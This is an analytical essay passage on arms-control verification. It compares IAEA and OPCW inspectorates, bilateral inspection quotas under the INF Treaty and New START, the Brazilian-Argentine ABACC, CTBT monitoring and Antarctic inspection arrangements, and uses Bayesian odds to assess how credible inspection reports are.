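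The Additional Protocol is a second, optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The agency published the model text in 1997. A state that accepts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for a building on a site where they are already working. Inspectors also no longer need the state's explicit acceptance. The state has three months to reject an inspector, and if it does nothing, the person may start work.

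As of June 30, 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force and 47 with safeguards agreements did not. The IAEA's conclusions for 2024 differed between the two groups.

| Agreement with the IAEA | States | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Full safeguards and an Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| Full safeguards and an Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
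| Full safeguards without an Additional Protocol | 31 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Full safeguards, with an old exemption for states that have little or no material | 15 | None |
| Agreements on particular items only (India, Israel and Pakistan) | 3 | The listed items stayed in peaceful use |
| Voluntary agreements with the five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 5 | Material at selected facilities stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow |

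The IAEA drew the conclusion that covers undeclared material for only 75 of the 190 states, or 39%. The others did not necessarily do anything wrong. In most cases the agency lacked the access or the time to say more. Withholding the conclusion from those states gives readers better information than certifying every state would, and it makes the conclusion more credible for the 75.

### A chemical plant under the convention

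The OPCW monitors a much larger industry than the IAEA does, and ordinary factories in it could make the ingredients of weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore divides chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other substances with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk but that could also be used in a weapon, and Schedule 2 falls between them. States must also declare plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, since the same equipment might be able to produce chemicals for weapons.

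The convention's text, published by the OPCW, requires a state to declare every site that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year, and sites that make more than 200 tonnes are open to inspection. Software picks the sites at random, with weights for geography and for what the OPCW knows about each plant. Because no government chooses the site, a visit doesn't imply an accusation.

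The text also limits how many of these visits one country can receive each year. For Schedule 3 sites and other organic chemical plants combined, the maximum is three plus 5% of the declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 20 sites can receive up to four inspections, or one for every five sites, while a country with 1,000 sites can receive up to 20, or one for every 50. A plant in the larger country might wait 50 years on average for a visit, even if the OPCW used its full allowance. The limit keeps countries with large chemical industries from bearing most of the inspection burden, but it also means that the largest industries have the smallest share of their sites inspected.

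If the software selects a factory that makes a Schedule 3 chemical, the state gets at least 120 hours' notice. The inspectors hear a briefing of up to three hours on arrival, and the inspection itself may last no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Their main task is to check that production matches the declaration and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. They concentrate on the declared plant and must negotiate access to the rest of the site.

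Under the general rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, inspectors bring their own approved equipment and may interview employees while an official of the inspected state is present. That official can object to a question as irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the state receives the question in writing, and the inspectors can note in their report any refusal to answer.

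States have less control over the choice of OPCW inspectors than INFCIRC/153 gives them over IAEA inspectors. The OPCW circulates a list of names, and each state accepts everyone on it whom it does not reject in writing within 30 days of acknowledging the list. A state may object to an inspector later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days, and a state that has received notice of an inspection may not remove anyone from that team. A government hiding a violation therefore cannot wait to see who is coming and then reject the best chemist. If refusals leave the OPCW with too few inspectors, the Director-General must refer the problem to the Executive Council.

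Inspectors can analyze samples on site. If questions remain at a Schedule 3 site, they may send samples to an outside laboratory, but only if the inspected state agrees. At least two laboratories must analyze each sample sent away, chosen from those the OPCW has designated in several countries. A wrong result from one laboratory, whether through error or pressure, would mislead the OPCW only if another laboratory's wrong result matched it. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for student debates by the World Federation of United Nations Associations, notes that laboratories must keep passing proficiency tests to retain their status. In these tests, they receive samples whose contents the organizers already know.

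Under the convention's rules on managed access, officials of the inspected state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They can restrict chemical analysis to testing for listed chemicals or their breakdown products. At a site with forty similar buildings, they can ask the inspectors to choose a few at random. In exceptional cases they can let only one inspector into a room. A state that uses these measures must still make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden area has no connection with chemical weapons.

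British officials tried these methods in a series of practice inspections at government sites. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002) records a presentation by John Walker of the British Foreign Office on what they learned. They found that inspectors could be given some form of access to any building, however sensitive. They also found that hosts who seemed too helpful made inspectors suspicious, because the inspectors felt they were being led. Nobody was hiding a weapons program in these exercises, so they show that a cooperative state can protect its secrets and still answer inspectors' questions. They do not establish that inspectors could tell whether a cover hid legitimately secret equipment, such as a radar screen, or evidence of a violation.

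### The right to challenge

Routine chemical inspections have the same weakness as a material balance, because they begin with declared sites. Koblentz points out in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) that the OPCW verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile, yet the government went on using chemical weapons. The convention addresses undeclared weapons through challenge inspections. H. R. Naidu Gade, who was a chief inspector with the OPCW for nearly a decade, devotes an article to these inspections (Gade 2013) and calls them the convention's most significant feature.

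Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to request an inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not. The request goes to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time and must include the information behind the suspicion. The inspected state receives the request at least 12 hours before the team arrives. No citizen of the accusing or accused state may be on the team, although the accusing state can propose an observer.

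The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three-quarters of its 41 members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. That takes 31 votes, so 11 members can ensure the inspection goes ahead by voting against the motion or abstaining. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sit on the council, the required number stays at 31, so nine of the remaining 39 members are enough.

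A state can have up to five days to clean up a site, however, because it can dispute the boundary of the area that inspectors want to enter. On top of the twelve hours' notice, the convention gives it up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country before it must provide access. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) singles out the negotiation over the perimeter as a contentious part of the procedure. In the meantime, inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site, which makes it harder to remove evidence but does not prevent anyone from destroying it inside. The inspection can then last up to 84 hours, day and night, unless the inspected state agrees to more.

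All member states receive the final report, which must describe how much access and cooperation the team had. The council then considers whether a violation occurred and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay some of the cost.

No state had used this right by 2021, almost 25 years after the convention took effect, and there is no public record of a request since. Tucker notes that by 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but had not requested an inspection. Greengarden argues that the United States, Britain and France should have requested one in 2018 before they bombed suspected chemical weapons sites in Syria.

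Tucker names three things a government considers before requesting an inspection: politics, the protection of intelligence sources, and the fear that the accused state will demand an inspection in return. Sources are at risk because the accuser must explain its suspicion to an organization whose members include the suspect and its friends. The British exercises suggest that an innocent state could keep most of its secrets during a return inspection, but its military might still prefer not to take the risk.

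An accuser also risks a misleading acquittal. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that a factory is making nerve agent, and gives inspectors a 50% chance of finding proof if it is. If they find nothing, the government should still put the chance that the factory is making nerve agent at about 43% (0.3 ÷ 0.7). But the accused state would announce that the inspectors had cleared it, and other governments might believe it. The stronger the inspectorate's reputation, the more this announcement would damage the accuser.

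These explanations are hard to test because governments rarely publish their reasons for not requesting an inspection. Supporters reply that the right to request one may deter violations even if nobody uses it, but this depends on the belief that some state would eventually ask, and every serious accusation that passes without a request weakens that belief. Officials were already worried about this in 2002. By then eight countries had held practice inspections, some with OPCW staff taking part, but the teams had only about ten people, far fewer than a large factory would need. The first real challenge inspection would therefore test the OPCW's logistics as well as the accused state's compliance.

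### What a permanent staff can offer

The most important argument for a standing inspectorate is that it examines every state by the same method. The OPCW puts factories of the same category in China, Belgium and Kenya into the same random draw, whereas American observers in Antarctica picked the stations that interested their government. Because the OPCW did not choose the country out of hostility, any discrepancy it finds is harder to dismiss as an enemy's accusation.

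The IAEA cannot use the same routine in every country, because some have a single research reactor and others a whole fuel industry. Its staff instead estimate how quickly a state could obtain material for a weapon, using standard processing times that experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped to set. They group the possible routes by whether they would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer, and concentrate on the fastest and most sensitive. The IAEA says this differentiates between states without discriminating among them, which is a reasonable defense because two states with the same capabilities and the same agreement should get the same treatment. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the latest version of its method to 45 states, all of which already had its most favorable conclusion.

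The claim of equal treatment is much weaker for states with different safeguards agreements. The five nuclear-weapon states volunteer facilities for safeguards and can withdraw material from them, while a country such as Japan must accept checks on all its nuclear material. This inequality comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and changing the inspectorate's staff could not remove it. The IAEA's record therefore provides little evidence of how an international inspectorate would fare inside the military programs of the most powerful states. The OPCW is a better precedent because the Chemical Weapons Convention imposed the same ban on all its members, and OPCW staff supervised the destruction of American and Russian stockpiles. According to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*, the convention had 193 parties in December 2025, and the destruction of all declared stockpiles finished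 in 2023.

Small states gain the most from a standing inspectorate. Most of the OPCW's 193 members could not assemble a team of weapons chemists, let alone send one around the world at short notice, but each has the right to request a challenge inspection and receive the report. By contrast, half of the Antarctic Treaty's parties have no right to name observers. Under nuclear safeguards, a small state gets the IAEA's conclusions but little of the evidence, because the agency is not allowed to give one country's data to another. The state has to trust the agency's judgment, but that may be better than having to decide which of two larger neighbors' intelligence services to believe.

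A permanent staff also accumulates records. An IAEA inspector checking the records of a thirty-year-old reactor can compare them with three decades of reports, earlier measurements and the histories of individual fuel rods. A state that lies must keep the lie consistent with everything it told the agency before and with what other countries reported about shipments to and from it. A new team of national observers might not notice an inconsistency. This benefit depends on steady funding. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget in November 2026.

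Skills accumulate more slowly than records at the OPCW, because its rules normally limit an employee to seven years. If recruitment were even and everyone stayed the full term, a seventh of the staff would leave each year and the average employee would have three and a half years' experience there. The limit lets more nationalities serve and keeps any group from controlling the organization for decades. It also creates a problem for independence, because an inspector in the sixth year may be hoping for a job with the government back home and may hesitate to embarrass it. A career service would have more experienced staff with less reason to please their governments, although member states might find it harder to remove poor performers.

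Defenders also argue that a standing inspectorate protects the inspected state's secrets better than national observers do. A government that sends an observer into a factory will learn whatever the observer learns, and it may own or subsidize the factory's competitor. INFCIRC/153 forbids the IAEA to pass such information to any state, organization or person, except for specific information that its Board and the staff concerned need for safeguards. No officer of a rival's army or intelligence service is supposed to be on an international team, and the inspected state can refuse anyone it suspects of being one.

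This protection is only partial. Inspectors remember what they have seen after they leave the agency, and foreign intelligence services can recruit international civil servants like anyone else. But for most factories the alternative is to admit people whose job is to report to a foreign government, so a company would reasonably prefer the IAEA.

### The price of consent

Critics answer that inspectors who need the inspected state's approval, and may enter only certain rooms, may see only what the state wants them to see, however expert they are. The need for approval and the limits on access are separate problems that deserve separate answers.

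The power to refuse inspectors does the most harm when they are hard to replace. Rejecting the few specialists who can recognize unusual enrichment equipment may cripple the work in that country, as the IAEA warned when Iran barred several of its most experienced inspectors in 2023. The model agreement lets the Board consider repeated refusals, but a state that chooses its targets carefully can stay below any obvious threshold. The OPCW's rule against last-minute removals is a partial remedy that the IAEA's negotiators could have copied. Another would be to let a state refuse only a fixed number of inspectors each year, so that it could keep out a suspected spy but not every specialist in a field.

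A state also reveals information when it refuses an inspector or denies access. When it rejects an IAEA inspector, the agency keeps a record, and a pattern of rejections among enrichment specialists is a reason for closer attention. There is no such record of an observer who was never on the list. OPCW inspectors must report the cooperation they received, so a denial of access can affect the result even if they never get inside.

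Restrictions on access are more serious, because they leave whole areas unexamined. If a state hides its forbidden work in a building with no declared nuclear material, inspectors will not find it by making more visits to the strategic points of its declared reactor. The Additional Protocol and the challenge inspection are meant to close this gap, but states can decline to sign the protocol, and none has ever requested a challenge inspection. The critics are right about this weakness in the regimes as they operate today. Their case is weaker if they conclude that states should rely on national observers instead, because the observers would face the same restrictions unless the inspected state gave them greater access than it gives the IAEA.

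A state might let a rival's inspectors into its nuclear plants in return for the same access to the rival's, as Washington and Moscow did with their missile bases. Few other governments can offer such an exchange. A country without a nuclear industry has no enrichment plants to open to its neighbor, but it can join an organization whose staff inspect both countries, and accept that the neighbor will have some say over which inspectors it admits.

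## The case for arrangements in between

When Washington and Moscow opened their missile bases to each other, they granted far less freedom of access than observers have in Antarctica. They agreed in writing on how many visits each side could make, to which sites and with how much notice. The inspectors were national, but their limits were as detailed as those the IAEA accepts. International bodies can also adopt features of national inspection, by letting a state that suspects a violation send a witness or by collecting data and leaving governments to judge compliance. Advocates of such mixtures want negotiators to assign each step of verification separately, to whoever is likely to do it best.

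Five existing designs assign the steps as follows.

| Design | Who picks the inspectors | Who may refuse them | Who holds the data | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty and New START | The inspecting government, from a list it has sent in advance | The host, which can object to names on the list | Both governments | Each government |
| ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine agency | The agency, from people the two governments propose | The agency's commission, which approves the list | The agency and the IAEA | The commission and the other country, with the IAEA judging separately |
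| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | The OPCW picks the team, and the accuser picks one observer | The accused can refuse the observer, but can no longer remove team members | The OPCW, which keeps the observer informed | The member states, through the Executive Council |
| Nuclear test ban (not in force) | The treaty organization, for visits to a suspected test site | Any member, when it first receives an inspector's name | A data center in Vienna, open to all members | Each state, with a council reviewing on-site findings |
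| Antarctic Protocol, Article 14(2)(b) | The consultative meeting | Not settled, though any consultative party could block a choice | Not settled, but all parties receive the report | The meeting considers the report and need not rule on it |

### Quotas between rivals

Article XI of the INF Treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. A team flew to an agreed airport and only then named the site it wanted to see from an agreed list. The host had nine hours to take the team there.

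The missile factory at Votkinsk needed permanent inspectors because it made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the INF Treaty allowed. The SS-25's first stage looked like that of the banned SS-20, and satellites could not show which missile was inside a closed canister. From July 1988, American inspectors at the gate could measure what came out and have up to eight canisters a year opened. Their right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended after thirteen years, in May 2001, but START I gave the United States a separate right to monitor the plant, so they stayed until December 2009. Russia did not let them stay under New START, but agreed to announce each solid-fuel missile's departure from the factory 48 hours in advance.

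New START, which took effect in February 2011, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Ten were for bases with deployed weapons and eight for places that held only non-deployed ones, such as storage depots. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts exposed enough of its front end for them to count the warheads under their covers. The U.S. State Department counted 328 inspections by the two sides before the pandemic halted them in March 2020. Two quotas of 18 over nine years come to 324, so the governments used practically their full quotas. A government can make a quota inspection without accusing the other side of anything, unlike a chemical weapons challenge inspection, which no state has ever requested. Unused quota inspections also expire at the end of the year.

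Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the verification systems of the INF Treaty, START I and New START. States made only a few known attempts at serious violations, and the systems detected all of them. This is a good record, although it would not include undetected violations, and inspectors were not solely responsible for it. The United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile from 2008 onward, seven years after INF inspections had ended, and American intelligence found the missile. National technical means had been part of these systems from the start, and by then they were the only part of the INF system still operating.

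An inspection quota lasts only as long as both sides want it to. In August 2022 Russia refused to let New START inspections resume, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching American bases. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. New START expired on February 5, 2026, ending the limits on weapons and the right to inspect, which neither side had used for almost six years. Each side still had its satellites, but the treaty's ban on interfering with them had expired too. A 1988 agreement on giving notice of long-range missile launches did not depend on New START.

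### Neighbors under a joint agency

Under military rule, Brazil and Argentina both ran nuclear programs that other countries suspected were meant to produce a bomb, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In July 1991 their elected governments promised each other to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro.

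Argentine inspectors check Brazilian plants, and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. Most of them normally work for their own country's nuclear organizations. ABACC calls them up for missions, during which they answer only to its secretariat. Each government appoints two of the four members of the commission that runs ABACC. If one country seriously breaches the agreement, the other may suspend or end it and inform the heads of the United Nations and the Organization of American States.

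Outsiders could not have relied on this arrangement alone, because two neighbors might agree to overlook each other's violations. In December 1991 the two countries and ABACC therefore signed an agreement with the IAEA, whose inspectors visit the same plants. The IAEA is supposed to avoid needlessly repeating ABACC's work, but it has to reach its own conclusions. The two bodies guard against different failures, because an Argentine engineer has a personal and national interest in knowing what Brazil is doing, while the IAEA has no reason to go along with an agreement between the two countries to overlook violations.

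The combination has not removed disputes over access. In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende and had put panels around the centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to protect their design. The IAEA wanted a clearer view, but after months of talks it agreed that inspectors could check the surrounding pipes and valves without seeing the centrifuges. Brazil had an extra reason to hide the design because the inspectors included nationals of Argentina, which had its own enrichment program.

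Neither ABACC nor the IAEA has reported a diversion of nuclear material in Argentina or Brazil. That is only weak evidence for the design, because both governments had already turned away from nuclear weapons when they founded ABACC. Neither country has accepted an Additional Protocol, so the IAEA's yearly conclusion for each covers only declared material. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, nevertheless agreed in 2011 to treat the arrangement as an acceptable substitute for the protocol when members consider selling enrichment technology.

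### A witness for the accuser

In a challenge inspection, the accusing state may send an observer with the OPCW's team. The observer can be one of its own citizens or come from a third country. The accused state is expected to accept the observer, and if it refuses, the OPCW must record the refusal in its final report.

The observer has no authority over the inspectors. The host decides how much of the site the observer may enter, which can be less than the inspectors see. But the inspectors must keep the observer informed of their findings. The observer may also make recommendations, which the inspectors follow only as far as they think fit. Throughout the visit, the observer can communicate with the accusing state's embassy.

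Sending an observer with the inspectors lets the accuser use intelligence that it did not want to include in its request. An observer who knows which building matters can suggest it to the team leader on site, when the accused has much less time left to prepare. The hosts will still notice which building the observer asks about and may work out how the accuser knew. The observer can also limit the damage from a misleading acquittal. If the inspectors find nothing because the hosts kept them out of two rooms, the accuser learns this from its own observer and can tell its allies.

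The observer may also make the result less credible to everyone else. If a team finds a violation after following an accuser's suggestions, it could be accused of letting the accuser run the inspection. The drafters therefore let the observer advise but not decide or write the report. Without a real case, nobody knows whether an accused state would respect that distinction or use the observer's presence to discredit the finding.

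### Shared sensors, separate verdicts

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 divides the work at a different point, between gathering data and interpreting it. Its monitoring system is designed to have 321 stations around the world, which detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and low-frequency waves in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Most are already operating, although the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. Baker noted in 2023 that eight of them had not done so. Russia became the ninth that November when it withdrew its ratification.

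The stations send their data to a center in Vienna, which locates each event, filters out those that look like earthquakes, and gives the member states the results and the raw data. Under the treaty, the member states make the final judgment about what an event was. A small country without seismologists can use the center's analysis, and a large one can combine the raw data with its own intelligence.

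Shared measurements make it harder for one government's suspicion to become accepted fact. In August 1997 American officials suspected that Russia had tested a nuclear weapon on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. Data from seismic stations in several countries placed the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometers from the test site, and by November the CIA had accepted that it was not a nuclear explosion. If only American sensors had recorded the event, the accusation might have lasted much longer.

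However, the system is less international than it appears, because each station belongs to its host country. In August 2019, several Russian air-sampling stations stopped transmitting within days of a deadly explosion at a Russian missile range. Stations in other countries can partly fill such a gap because radioactive particles and seismic waves cross borders, but they can't make up for the loss of a camera inside a factory.

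If the data leave doubt, any member could request an on-site inspection once the treaty is in force, based on the shared data, its own national technical means or both. At least 30 of the 51 members of an Executive Council would have to vote for the inspection, so 22 could stop it by voting no or abstaining. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless at least 31 of 41 members vote against it. A government that abstains to avoid offending anyone therefore helps the accused under the test ban and the accuser under the chemical convention.

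### Observers named by the treaty meeting

*Article 14 Inspection* of the 1991 Antarctic Protocol calls for inspections by the consultative parties, "individually or collectively," and describes two kinds of observers. A party may name its own nationals, as under the original treaty. Under paragraph 2(b), the consultative meeting may also designate observers, who would follow procedures that the meeting establishes.

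That paragraph contains no nationality requirement. The meeting could pick a Canadian or a Belarusian, whose governments are not allowed to send observers themselves, or a specialist who works for no government. Such observers would have the same access to stations, ships and aircraft as national observers, and could see the environmental records kept there. They would be there to protect the environment and check compliance with the Protocol, not to look for weapons.

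In 2016 the consultative parties set up a group to discuss how they conduct inspections. Nine governments and a coalition of environmental organizations answered its questions, but Russia and China did not. The group's leaders, the Netherlands, the Republic of Korea and the United States, summarized the answers in *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017). In its answer, France pointed out that the meeting had never used its power to designate observers, and thought that doing so might help identify the right targets and motivate more parties to take part.

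The report partly supports the point about targets. An attached list, first compiled in 2012, has at least thirty facilities with no recorded inspection since 1998. They include two year-round stations last inspected in 1994, Russia's Mirny and France's own Dumont d'Urville. Many of the others are small summer camps, and Australia preferred to spend limited resources on major facilities with greater environmental risks. France agreed that a facility should not be visited only because it had never been inspected. A common program could still ensure that somebody inspected the neglected year-round stations.

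The other governments defended their freedom to act alone. Britain wrote that each party must choose for itself whether to take part in an inspection program, and Norway took much the same view. The United States wanted no official policy favoring either individual or joint inspections. Argentina observed that joint inspections come mainly from ad hoc deals between two countries, not from multilateral decisions. These statements did not quite reject the French idea, because the governments were answering a question about joint inspections that described inspection as each party's individual right, and a team sent by the meeting need not take that right from anyone. The group recommended that the parties discuss France's option at their 2017 meeting.

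There is no sign that the parties have since used the meeting's power to name observers. Chile and Argentina asked the 2019 meeting to set up a new group on improving inspections, but the parties did not create one, according to the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Final Report* for that year. Some parties worried that a system for tracking inspections could make the right to inspect less flexible. The report's record of the agenda item on inspections does not mention observers named by the meeting. Under the same item, the 2023 *Final Report* lists only Britain's informal inspection of one of its own sites. In May 2026, Press and McGee proposed modernizing inspections through more use of aircraft and new airborne technology, but did not suggest using this power.

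The parties would have to agree on procedures by consensus before they could send common inspectors. Jiji Press reported in *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (2026) that China and Russia opposed the proposal to protect emperor penguins, which was enough to defeat it. Either country could also block a proposal for common inspectors. Agreeing once on a standing roster and a random draw of stations would avoid a new decision for each visit, but any party could veto that first agreement too.

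Governments have agreed on common procedures for inspecting fishing in the Antarctic. According to a European regulation on EUR-Lex, member states of the 1980 convention on Antarctic marine life designate inspectors, who follow common rules when boarding ships. The country whose flag a ship flies prosecutes on the evidence they bring back. Governments may have found this easier to accept because the inspectors mostly inspected commercial vessels, not government stations.

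### Joint inspections in Antarctica

Governments have mostly cooperated on Antarctic inspections without involving the meeting. In 2005, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Antarctic Peninsula under the microscope*, Britain invited an Australian and a Peruvian to join an inspection of the peninsula. The team inspected 20 stations, five historic sites and a tourist ship, covering the activities of 14 countries. CSIS credits Britain with seven joint inspections, more than any other country. *The utility of inspections*, a 2016 study from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, counts such cooperation among the practical and political achievements of Antarctic inspection.

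A joint team can share the cost of a ship and include people who speak the hosts' language. In the 2017 report, Argentina suggested that one country could provide the transport while the other did the research and wrote the inspection report. South Africa said a joint team could be more objective. Australia warned that joint inspections are often harder to plan, and Germany recommended no more than three countries per team. Every government that described its own experience of joint inspections in the 2017 report called it positive.

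Whether a joint team is more objective depends on which countries join. Argentina and Chile inspected American, Ukrainian, British and Bulgarian facilities together in early 2019, and invited observers from Uruguay and South Korea. The two countries' territorial claims in Antarctica overlap, which gives each some reason to correct the other. But both dispute Britain's claim, so their shared criticism of a British site would carry less weight than shared criticism of the Bulgarian station.

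The United States and Russia carried out joint inspections in January and December 2012. In January their team visited stations run by New Zealand, Italy and France. An outsider had more reason to trust its findings than those of two allies, since American and Russian officials were unlikely to favor the same host for the same reason. The inspections covered other countries' stations, so they did not show that the two could jointly inspect each other. CSIS also places the inspections in the "reset", a period when both governments were trying to improve relations.

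A 2024 commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, recommends more joint inspections and a regular, planned program of them. Such a program could reach neglected stations without the meeting having to name observers, as long as stations could not learn from the schedule when to expect visitors. The United States noted in 2017 that the right to make surprise inspections limits how widely a government can announce its plans.

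### Why divide the work

The strongest argument for combining national and international roles is that no single actor is the best choice for every step. A state that suspects a violation is well placed to say where to look, but a permanent international staff is better placed to convince outsiders of what was found. Challenge inspections therefore let the state start the process and an international team investigate. Under the test ban, all members receive the measurements because seismic records are useful to everyone and reveal few secrets.

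A mixed team can also produce a far more credible finding than either member could alone. Suppose two inspectors visit a station, one from a rival of the host and one from its ally. The rival's inspector would allege a violation in 90% of cases where one exists and 30% of cases where none does. The ally's inspector would do so in 20% and 1% of cases. An accusation is therefore 3 times as likely when there is a violation as when there is none if it comes from the rival's inspector, and 20 times as likely if it comes from the ally's. If the two judge independently, both would sign an accusation in 18% of guilty cases and 0.3% of innocent ones, a ratio of 60. Real colleagues discuss what they saw, so the true gain would be smaller, but even a much smaller gain would matter.

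### Vetoes and blame

The same figures support the main objection. If the team can report only what both inspectors accept, it will fail to report 82% of real violations, because the ally's inspector usually refuses to sign. The rival's inspector alone would report 90% of them. Shared control then makes accusations very believable but rare, much as it did with the armistice commission's evenly split teams in Korea. The test ban's requirement of 30 votes creates a similar risk before anyone has seen the site.

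Two inspectors can share a task without either having a veto. Each could file a report, letting outsiders see whether they agree. Even if Brazil persuaded Argentina to be lenient, the IAEA could still reach its own conclusion. A mixed design tends to help when each participant can act alone and to hurt when each needs the other's permission. Negotiators may still prefer to require permission, because a state that fears false accusations wants a way to stop them and may not sign without one.

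The objection about responsibility is harder to answer. Suppose two agencies check the same plant and each has a 60% chance of detecting a diversion. If they work independently, at least one will detect it 84% of the time. But each may relax because the other is there. If their chances fall to 35%, at least one will detect it only about 58% of the time, slightly less often than a single agency that knew it was alone. If they miss a diversion, each can use the other's inspections as an excuse. Requiring the IAEA to reach its own conclusions about Brazil and Argentina helps to prevent the agencies from relying on each other in this way, but the instruction to avoid needless duplication encourages it.

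The test ban treaty leaves unclear who is responsible for judging whether a country has broken it. Its data center can publish the time, place and size of an explosion, but its staff may not declare a violation. More than 170 governments could do so, but none would be required to. A government that depends on the suspected country for gas or loans could call the data inconclusive and wait for another government to make the accusation.

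## Whose findings are believed

Most of the governments judging test ban data would depend on someone else's reading of it, much as they depend on inspectors' reports about a site that few outsiders will ever enter. Supporters of international inspectorates expect governments to believe an inspector who gains nothing from the result. Supporters of national observers answer that a rival looks harder for violations, so it means more when the rival finds none. Both claims can be true, because the first is about accusations and the second is about clean reports.

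### How far a report should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here when it is written in odds:

*Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The prior odds are the reader's odds of a violation before the report, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. A 10% chance of a violation means odds of 1 to 9. For an accusation, the likelihood ratio is the measure of credibility used earlier, the rate of true alarms divided by the rate of false ones. For a clean report, it is how often guilty states receive one divided by how often innocent states do.

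The numbers in the first two rows of the table are assumed, not estimated from a real treaty. The rival searches harder than the inspectorate but is also more likely to allege a violation that never happened. The reader starts with a 10% probability that a violation occurred.

| | Rival's observers | International inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Report a violation when there is one | 90% | 70% |
| Report a violation when there is none | 30% | 2% |
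| Chance of a violation after an accusation | 25% | about 80% |
| Chance of a violation after a clean report | about 1.6% | about 3.3% |

The rival makes an accusation in 90% of guilty cases and 30% of innocent ones, a ratio of 3, so its accusation turns odds of guilt of 1 to 9 into 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. The inspectorate makes one in 70% of guilty cases and 2% of innocent ones, a ratio of 35, so its accusation turns the same odds into 35 to 9, or about 80%. A clean report is stronger evidence of innocence when it comes from the rival, which gives one in 10% of guilty cases and 70% of innocent ones. That ratio is 1/7, compared with a little under 1/3 for the inspectorate (30 ÷ 98).

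The rival's advantage on clean reports could easily disappear. If it found 75% of violations instead of 90%, its clean report would leave about a 3.8% chance of a violation, which is worse than the inspectorate's figure. A short visit or a wish to stay on good terms with the host could easily reduce detection that much. The inspectorate's advantage on accusations is much more secure. The rival would have to cut its false alarm rate from 30% to about 2.6% to match it. That might happen if the rival had to release photographs and samples for others to check, because readers could then judge the evidence instead of the accuser's motives.

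Suppose a rival state's observers and the international inspectorate visit the same site, and the observers allege a violation while the inspectorate finds nothing. If their errors are independent, the two reports almost cancel out, and the reader would put the probability of a violation at about 9%.

### Three audiences

These figures describe a reader in a third state, which has no inspectors at the site. The inspecting government may reasonably draw a different conclusion from the same report. It knows its team and may believe that the team raises a false alarm in only 5% of innocent cases, not 30%. An accusation then raises its estimate of the chance of a violation from 10% to 67%, while the outsiders' estimate rises only to 25%. Neither side has made a mistake in its reasoning, but the inspecting government is likely to feel that others are ignoring plain evidence. If officials picked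 the team to confirm what they already suspected, however, the government may be fooling itself, and the outsiders' estimate of the false alarm rate may be the better one.

The accused state usually knows whether it has broken the rules, so it cares mainly about what the report will make others believe. Under the assumed numbers, an innocent state has a 98% chance of a clean report from the inspectorate and a 70% chance from the rival. For a guilty state, the chances are 30% and 10%. Since both have a better chance with the inspectorate, a government's insistence on international inspectors does not by itself show whether it has something to hide.

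### When bias helps

Political scientists have studied when a decision maker should listen to a source with a known bias. In 1985 Randall Calvert showed that a rational decision maker may do best to consult a source that shares their leanings. Advice has value only if it might change the decision, and a biased adviser who recommends the opposite of what everyone expects is very informative. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy, where such unexpected advice can help a leader avoid a serious mistake.

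A hypothetical government is 70% sure of a violation and will impose sanctions if it thinks the chance is above one in three. A clean report from the inspectorate in the table would lower its estimate to 42%, so it would still impose them. A clean report from the rival would lower the estimate to 25%, which is below the threshold for sanctions.

Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) reaches a related result for mediators through a different argument. In Kydd's model, a state must decide how much to concede to an opponent that may be willing to fight, and a mediator has some information about the opponent. Larger concessions make war less likely, so a mediator who cares only about peace will warn that the opponent is ready to fight whether or not this is true, and the state will ignore the warning. A mediator who shares some of the state's dislike of concessions has a reason to give the warning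 only when it is true. Too much bias makes the mediator unreliable again, because a mediator who dislikes concessions even more than the state does would hide a real danger.

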